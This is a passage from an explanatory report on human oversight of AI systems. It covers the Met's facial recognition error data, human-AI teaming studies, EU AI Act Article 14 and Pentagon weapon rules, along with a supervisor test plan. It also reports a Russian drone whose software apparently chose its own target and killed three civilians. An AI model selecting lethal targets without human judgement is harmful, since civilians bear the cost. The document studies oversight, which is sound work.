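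London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses live facial recognition (LFR) heavily. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* puts the Met's latest annual total at 4.2 million faces scanned and more than 1,100 arrests. The table shows periods that also have figures on false alerts.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
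| Met, fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | Over 170 |
| Met, first four deployments of 2026 | 61,000 | 0 | 15 |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first row comes from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) and BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met describes ten false alerts among three million faces as a rate of 0.0003%. The share of alerts that are false would matter more to someone the software flags. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, that share was at most about 1%, which is still very good.

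Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met called the sample very small and said that none of the imbalances was statistically significant. Whether this imbalance is significant depends partly on how many of the people scanned were Black. If half were, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5% of the time. If a fifth were, that would happen less than once in 10,000 times. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because a face can match only someone who is on it.

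The officers' checks caught some of the errors, and four of the ten people were not stopped. The other six were, and ADS's *Met report reveals LFR making capital safer* (2025), a repost of the force's own announcement, reports that each of those conversations lasted under five minutes. Ten cases are far too few to measure how well officers compare faces. No force in these figures acted on alerts without an officer's check, so the figures don't directly test that design either.

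Correct alerts often led to no action. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 33 alerts from the first four deployments, none recorded as false. Fifteen ended in arrest, four had some other outcome and 14 resulted in no action. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records a similar day in January, when eight correct alerts led to three arrests and five cases of no action. An officer may have decided that a stop was unnecessary or may have lost the person in the crowd, but the totals do not separate the two. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most of the people flagged in the Met's annual report were not wanted for arrest.

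These records cannot show how many wanted people the software missed, because nobody knows who those people were and their pictures no longer exist. The Met's log also gives the minimum score for an alert, which was 0.64 in those four deployments. As with radar, a higher threshold means fewer false alerts but more misses, so a low count of false alerts is weak evidence that the system finds wanted people.

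In the rail trial, British Transport Police got one alert from more than 500,000 faces, and it was false. At the rate of arrests in Croydon, that many faces would have led to about 180 arrests. The gap could mean that hardly anyone on the watchlist used those stations, or that the cameras failed to recognise the people who did, and the results don't show which. The trial cost over £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time.

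The quality of the human check is also uncertain. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the UK's data protection regulator found the Met was not refreshing its officers' training in live facial recognition or officially recording who had completed it.

### Does a person improve the software?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In most of these arrangements, people assume that software and a person together will beat either alone, which was not true on average in these experiments. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to gain when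 the person alone was better than the AI alone, and to lose when the AI was better.

Suppose a drone labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly, and the commander would label 75 correctly on her own. She overrules the drone 15 times, correcting five of its mistakes but changing ten of its correct labels to wrong ones. Together they get 85 right, which is ten more than she would alone and five fewer than the drone would alone.

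The AI systems in the meta-analysis are several generations old, so its measurements of AI performance are now mostly of historical interest. Its finding about combining people with AI may be less outdated, because the loss comes from people not knowing when to overrule the AI. In nearly all of the experiments, the person received the AI's input and made the final decision, so the results are evidence about in-the-loop designs. They are little evidence about a supervisor with a veto, who may leave most outputs alone.

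Later medical trials look more favourable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical work, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where randomised trials exist. However, the breast-screening trial MASAI compared AI-supported radiologists with radiologists without AI, the easier of Vaccaro and colleagues' two standards, and had no group in which software worked alone.

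A Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower in 2023 came closer to the harder standard. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus software found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. Software alone also performed about as well as two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie. The software acted as an independent second reader instead of giving advice that the radiologist could accept or reject, and a specialist settled disagreements. That may be why the radiologist's judgement did not simply weaken the software's. People in Kunar's mammogram experiment likewise did better when they searched before seeing the software's marks.

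### Why designers take the person out

Speed is the most familiar reason. A heavy missile attack or an emergency stop can leave no time for a person to react.

A sensing system can produce too much data for a person to review, even when decisions are not urgent. In its first deployment of 2026, in Ilford, the Met scanned about 18,000 faces in six hours against a watchlist of nearly 17,000 people, which makes some 300 million possible comparisons. Officers could judge the 12 resulting alerts only because the software had already discarded everything else without human review.

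In medicine, the pressure comes more from staffing. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German screening programmes that are short of radiologists and about to invite more age groups. Their radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal. Bernstein and colleagues cite a study that found the workload of on-call emergency radiologists quadrupled between 2006 and 2020. Software that clears normal scans would also relieve people of the kind of search in which they are most likely to miss something.

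Jamming can remove a supervisor whom the designers wanted to keep. A drone pilot needs a radio link to see the drone's video and to steer, so an enemy who blocks that link can stop the pilot from doing either. The war in Ukraine has made jamming a strong motive for moving decisions on board the drone. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia wanted to depend less on satellite navigation, which Ukraine had become good at disrupting.

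Both sides have for some time used a more limited kind of autonomy, in which the operator picks a target while the link still works and software steers the drone over the last stretch. A person must still choose the target, although nobody may be able to call off the attack once the link is lost. If the system also picks the target, no person has to make that choice.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

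On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a building next to it and exploded, killing three civilians. The New York Times reported in August that software had been choosing the drone's target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) attributes this claim to Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. They said operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where the software was to select what to hit.

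The evidence is strongest for the hardware. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish account of the newspaper's investigation, says that its journalists saw two unexploded drones from earlier attacks. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that can run vision software, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photographs was its product. These modules show what a drone might be able to do, but they don't establish how one operated on 6 July.

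Ukrainian specialists also noticed that the drones had no antennas for remote control. Rzeczpospolita points out that this does not prove that software chose the target, because a drone could also fly a programmed route without a link. The stronger evidence is an unencrypted module that, according to the specialists, held pictures of terrain and code for recognising certain objects, including propane tanks. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, also reports readable recognition software in the wreckage. These accounts don't make clear whether the module came from the drone that killed the three people or from a similar one.

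The drone never reached the propane tanks, so the claim that it was aiming for them is an inference. The interpretation of its code comes from one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of such a Russian system killing civilians. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* also reports her view that the technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. Headlines saying that AI guided the drone "entirely" go too far, because even in the Ukrainian account, people chose the petrol station.

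If that account is right, the drone was human-out-of-the-loop when it chose its final target. A supervisor might still not have prevented the deaths. A person watching the video might have seen people nearby and turned the drone away, or might have steered it around the wall and hit the tanks. The operators had already decided to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, so it isn't clear that giving them a veto would have protected anyone.

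### Removing the person or keeping one

The case for autonomy is strongest when no person could act in time or reach the machine. The alternatives are then a cruder machine or no action at all. A car that brakes for a pedestrian by itself is better than one that waits for a driver who is looking away. Adding a veto that nobody can use would not make the car safer, and it might give someone a reason to test the software less thoroughly.

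Supporters can also point out that people make mistakes. If software is more accurate than the person checking it, the checks may do more harm than good, as in many of Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments. Radiologists also have limited time, and each normal scan that software can safely clear leaves them more time for difficult scans.

These arguments depend on knowing how the software performs where people will use it. Performance can be measured in breast screening, where doctors eventually learn about many of the cancers that screening missed. Measuring it on a battlefield is much harder, because the enemy deliberately changes the conditions and nobody keeps a complete record of what a drone failed to recognise. A flaw in one model can also produce the same mistake in every hospital or drone that runs it, whereas two tired radiologists may overlook different cancers.

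The best argument for keeping a person is that correctly detecting something doesn't settle what to do about it. This holds even if people are no better than software at recognising things. Software might identify a propane tank perfectly and still have no way to tell whether destroying it is worth the danger to the people standing beside it. A correct face match doesn't settle whether to stop somebody in front of their children for a minor offence. A person may also notice a danger that nobody trained the software to look for.

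In Biometric Update's report on the rail trial, Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, accepts that facial recognition works but says the police should show that using it was proportionate. An officer who compares two pictures at a station can't decide whether it was proportionate, because someone settled that before the cameras went up.

The argument for human judgement fails when the person has little to go on besides the machine's conclusion, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. In such cases, having a person there may only make it easier to blame someone afterwards.

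Much of the disagreement disappears when the argument is about particular decisions. Few people would want an officer to check all 300 million face comparisons, or software to make the arrest. The jammed drone is a hard case because the arguments for automation and for human judgement both apply. Nobody can supervise the drone without a link, but it may find civilians beside its target. The software has to act alone if the drone flies, but that doesn't mean it can make the judgement. When it can't, the person's last useful decision is whether to launch.

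No large trial has compared all three designs on the same task, so the table below combines evidence from use with the smaller experiments, the error calculations and the cases.

| | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop | Human-out-of-the-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | As fast as the person answers | As fast as the machine, plus any veto window | As fast as the machine |
| Cost of the person's silence | Real targets get no response | False alerts turn into actions | None at the time, since the machine never waits for anyone |
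| Errors a person can catch | False alerts, given independent evidence; misses only by searching beyond the requests | The same, but false alerts only within the time available | None in the individual case; later review can prevent repeats |
| Workload | Rises with every request | Long periods of watching, with sudden bursts of work | Little during operation, more in testing and review |
| Typical human failure | Approving without looking | Losing attention, or stepping in too late | Setting poor limits beforehand, or never reviewing the results |
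| Suitable conditions | The action is irreversible or intrusive, and waiting does little harm | Delay is costly, most actions are reversible, and the supervisor has a usable veto window | No person could act in time, the task is narrow and well tested, and a wrong action does limited harm |

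## What the rules require, and how to test supervision

EU law requires some parts of good supervision for high-risk AI systems, while the rules for weapons remain much looser. None of these rules sets the share of a machine's errors that a supervisor must catch, and only testing can show what share a supervisor actually catches.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints Article 14 in full.

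The table applies the Act's main clauses to the river search and to face recognition. The drone is only an illustration, since civil drones come under EU aviation law and the Act mostly affects them indirectly. The Act also excludes systems solely for military use.

| Clause | What people must be able to do | Example | Whom it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, and detect anomalies | Know that the vision model fails in fog, and notice the fog | Mainly a supervisor |
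| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a confident label can be wrong | Both, but especially people who decide on the system's recommendations |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know what "person, 91%" means | Both |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject a sighting, or cancel the tracking | An approver disregards, a supervisor overrides or reverses |
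| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Make the drone hover clear of the swimmer | A supervisor |
| 5 | Verify an identification separately, by at least two people, before the deployer acts on it | Two guards each compare a face with the watchlist picture | An approver |

The five clauses of paragraph 4 apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives the provider a lot of discretion. None of them mentions a veto window, so the provider has to work out whether an action needs one, and how long it should be, from the general duty to make oversight effective.

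Sterz and colleagues link clauses 4(d) and 4(e) to two of their four conditions for effective oversight, causal power and self-control, and they find the article consistent with their condition about knowledge. Paragraph 4 does not cover the remaining condition, that the person wants to reduce the risk. A reviewer paid by the number of alerts cleared could have every ability the paragraph lists and still clear every alert without checking it.

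Baum and Laux argue that oversight under Article 14 is a supervisor's role, because it requires someone who is prepared to monitor a process from outside and intervene. They think a good supervisor may protect people better than an approver whose only purpose is to keep a decision from counting as "solely" automated under EU data protection law. Their reading fits most of paragraph 4 but not paragraph 5, under which no one may act on a match until two people confirm it. Paragraph 5 requires this check "in addition" to the other measures, so it is perhaps best treated as a separate safeguard. On that reading, a face-recognition system needs approvers for its matches and a supervisor for the system as a whole.

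### A duty to be aware

Clause 4(b) requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias Article 14 names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. But the deployer also controls some of the causes, such as how many drones the commander watches and for how many hours. A separate article requires deployers to assign people with the necessary competence, but it doesn't extend the awareness duty to deployers.

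Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. Proving that somebody relied too much on a machine requires knowing the right answer, which often doesn't exist for decisions such as hiring. This is less of a problem in sensing, where a tester can show the commander a log and already know what it is. Awareness is still a weak target, because a person can pass a quiz about automation bias and still defer to the drone. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to the latest research on the bias.

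### Two people for one face

Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, in which software picks people out by comparing their faces or other features with a database. It doesn't cover a passport gate that only checks whether travellers match their own passports.

Suppose each checker accepts 95% of true matches and 20% of false ones. If both must accept a match and their errors are independent, about 90% of true matches get through (0.95²) and 4% of false ones (0.2²). The second checker therefore removes 80% of the remaining false matches and 5% of the remaining true ones. In practice the gain will be smaller, because a lookalike who fools the first checker will often fool the second, though the requirement to check "separately" should at least stop one checker from copying the other.

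The exception is broad, because EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for a second person in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The police could use this exception, but a shopping centre could not.

A stricter rule applies first to live police use in public places. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement among the practices prohibited since February 2025, though the Act itself allows narrow exceptions, such as a search for a missing person. The Act does not apply to London's police because the UK has left the EU.

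### The new dates

The duties in Article 14 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them.

| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including biometrics, law enforcement and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

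The first date was originally 2 August 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), legislators gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay, but the new dates won't move if the standards are late again. The standards matter because a provider who follows them will benefit from a presumption that the system complies, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

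According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the Act's requirements start to apply to it comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A private clinic could therefore keep using mammography software released in early 2028 for years without Article 14 ever applying to it.

### How the Pentagon sorts its weapons

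US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, classifies weapons by whether a person or the system selects the target after activation.

| Category in the 2023 version | Who selects the targets | What the operator can do afterwards | Nearest design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects individual targets or specific groups of targets | Possibly nothing | In the loop for selection |
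| Operator-supervised autonomous | The system | Stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage | On the loop |
| Other autonomous | The system | Possibly nothing | Out of the loop |

Under the first row, a missile that homes in on a ship after launch is semi-autonomous if an operator chose the ship, even though nobody can call the missile back.

The definition alone doesn't make clear what the phrase "specific target groups" covers. In the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia strike, operators chose a petrol station and software chose what to hit there. A weapon like that might be semi-autonomous if everything at the station counts as one target group, but it is autonomous if the operators chose only a place to look.

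The label helps determine whether senior officials have to review a weapon. They must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are certain operator-supervised weapons, such as those that defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles.

All of these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Directive does not define "appropriate", and US officials have defended this flexibility by arguing that the right level differs between weapons and situations. The rule requires judgment over the use of force in general, not necessarily over each target, so a commander who decides where, when and against what kind of object to switch a weapon on may satisfy it without seeing any of the targets.

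The Directive requires realistic testing, trained operators, and controls and status displays that operators can understand. It does not specify how much time an operator must have to veto an engagement, or what share of wrong engagements the operator should be able to stop. A Patriot crew that had a minute to decide and a misleading symbol on its display might have met the standard on paper.

### Geneva and London

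States have argued for more than a decade about whether to write a binding international rule. The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding limits.

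News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the mandate gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Before the conference, the group had already agreed on elements that such an instrument might contain. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

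Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* relays a Reuters report that about 100 countries supported binding rules and that opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the block on formal negotiations to Russia. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block them.

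The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots would also prohibit weapons that humans cannot "meaningfully" control. A ban on targeting people is fairly easy to apply, since it depends on what the weapon is for. "Meaningfully" has the same weakness as the Pentagon's "appropriate", because a treaty that used the word without a test of human performance would leave each country to judge its own operators.

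In Britain, the debate is about whether a person must select each target. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The policy gives the example of a ship attacked by hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than anyone could react. In 2023, a House of Lords committee pressed the government to define autonomous weapons and guarantee human control over them, but the government declined to adopt a definition.

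The ship example is a good argument for relaxing human control over target selection, but only when the target is a missile, the surroundings are open sea and the alternative is being hit. The argument doesn't apply in a town, where the target may be a person and the attacker can often wait. A policy that lists the permitted situations would be easier to defend than one that relies on "context", because an outsider could check whether a given attack fell under one of them.

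### Oversight that reduces harm

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, a standard that all these rules lack. On this view, a supervisor who cancels often has achieved nothing unless the cancellations reduce harm.

They divide a system into two layers. The task layer is the work, which in the river search includes the drone, the boat crew and the rules. The oversight layer contains the commander, the software that alerts her, and the organisation that sets her hours and authority. The layers connect through monitoring, in which information goes from the task to the overseer, and intervention, in which the overseer changes the task. Either process can fail for reasons outside the software, as in Baltimore County, where the reviewers cancelled the alert but the cancellation never reached the principal.

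The oversight layer can have several levels. For example, a commander might cancel a false sighting during the search, an engineer might notice over a month that false sightings increase at dusk, and a compliance officer might check that the service follows the law. Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a form for describing such arrangements and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the form showed that two official overseers might each leave the job to the other. The form can help find such problems, but it doesn't measure how well anyone oversees.

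Measuring reduced harm requires weighting each kind of error by how bad it is. In the river example, the commander's vetoes prevented about 355 false descents for each swimmer lost as a result. Her supervision reduced harm only if the service considers a lost swimmer less bad than about 355 false descents. The service should therefore set the weights before the test, when nobody knows which result they will favour.

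### A test plan for the river

The test needs a simulator built from recorded searches, so that the drones respond to commands and the commander's mistakes endanger nobody. The inserted errors should be mistakes the drones have actually made, such as missing swimmers or labeling floating logs "person", because invented errors may be easier to spot.

| Condition | What the testers do | What they measure |
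|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watch | Insert misses and false alarms throughout a four-hour shift | Share caught, time to intervene, correct sightings wrongly cancelled |
| Lost link | Cut the link without warning, sometimes for 30 seconds and sometimes for 5 minutes | What the drone does meanwhile, and how soon the commander understands the situation again |
| Simultaneous alerts | Release two errors, and later four, with the same 60-second deadline | How many she corrects in time, and in which order |
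| No supervisor | Run the same searches with nobody at the console | The harm the machine does alone |

The test should last a whole shift because attention fades, and a 20-minute demonstration would show only the commander's best work. She should also have her usual radio traffic and paperwork, because a test without them would not measure how well she supervises under her normal workload.

Testers can easily overlook the last row, but they need it to tell whether the commander's corrections outweigh the correct sightings she cancels. Running the same searches both ways makes the comparison fair. Testers can also add a version that waits for approval, to compare all three designs on one task.

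The catch rate counts only errors corrected before the deadline. If the commander notices 130 of 139 errors but corrects only 112 in time, she has noticed 94% of them, but her catch rate is 81%. Her average response time would make her look faster than she is, because it leaves out the errors she never noticed. A better measure is the share of all 139 errors that she corrected within 10 seconds, 30 seconds and so on.

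She can't correct anything while the link is down, so errors made during that time shouldn't count against her skill, though the harm they cause should count against the design. Similarly, if four alerts arrive at once and she has time for only two, she should get a perfect score for correcting two, even though the service as a whole did badly.

### How many errors to insert

Suppose the testers expect a catch rate of about 90% and want to know it within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula is

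*n* = *z*² · *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the expected catch rate, *d* is the margin and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives

*n* = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138.3

so the testers need 139 errors. If the commander catches 125 of them, the catch rate is 90%, and a more exact method gives a range of about 84% to 94%. If the true rate might be nearer 50%, the same margin takes 385 errors.

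The 139 errors should all be of the same kind, because a combined rate could hide that a commander catches nearly every false alarm but hardly any misses.

The formula is also valid only if each error is an independent trial. Errors are not independent if some commanders are better than others or if one tiring night affects every error in a shift. A common correction is to multiply the required number of errors by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of errors in a shift and ρ is the correlation between them. With five errors per shift and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, and the testers need 195 errors, or 39 shifts. Several commanders should share those shifts, since results from one commander would apply only to that person.

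Testing whether attention fades requires even more errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the share of errors caught fell from 95% in the first hour to 85% in the fourth, testers need about 140 errors in each of those hours.

The hardest part of the test is presenting errors at realistic rates. The drone makes about 200 false alarms in a search of 10,000 scenes, so a single search provides enough of them. But it misses only one swimmer per search, so collecting 139 misses would take 139 searches. Putting all 139 into one four-hour shift would mean a miss every 1.7 minutes. People find far more targets when targets are common, so the test would overstate the commander's performance.

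A workable compromise is to insert about five misses per shift in most shifts and leave the rest at the natural rate. The natural-rate shifts will contain too few misses for a precise figure, but a much lower catch rate in them would suggest that the other shifts overstate real performance. Several rescue services with the same drone could also pool their results if their commanders do similar work.

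### A stop button is not a result

Few organisations will want to pay for 39 shifts in a simulator. Langer and colleagues describe a cheaper alternative, a checklist with entries such as "There is a stop button". They see advantages in both methods. A checklist is quick and gives small companies something definite to follow, while a proper test requires researchers, time and money, and its results may not apply to another workplace.

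A working button does not ensure that the commander will stop errors. Suppose she notices 70% of errors, recognises 80% of those as errors, and presses the button in time for 90% of the ones she recognises. She then stops about half of all errors (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9), even if the button never fails. The Tempe test car had working brakes and a steering wheel, so it would have passed an inspection that checked only for those controls.

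The sample entry also omits clause 4(e)'s requirement that the system halt in a safe state. A button that cuts a drone's motors above a swimmer would satisfy the entry and could kill the swimmer. An inspector has to press the button in different situations to find out whether the system halts safely.

A checklist can quickly reveal some failures of supervision. If a stop button is missing, for example, an inspector can discover within a minute that nobody can stop the system that way. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests of people, for instance by testing them when a checklist gives an unclear result. That seems too lenient for a system that can injure someone, because a checklist can give a clear result even when the supervisor misses half the errors. It would be safer to require a test before such a system enters service and a shorter one after major software updates,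 since an update can replace errors the commander has learned to recognise with new ones.
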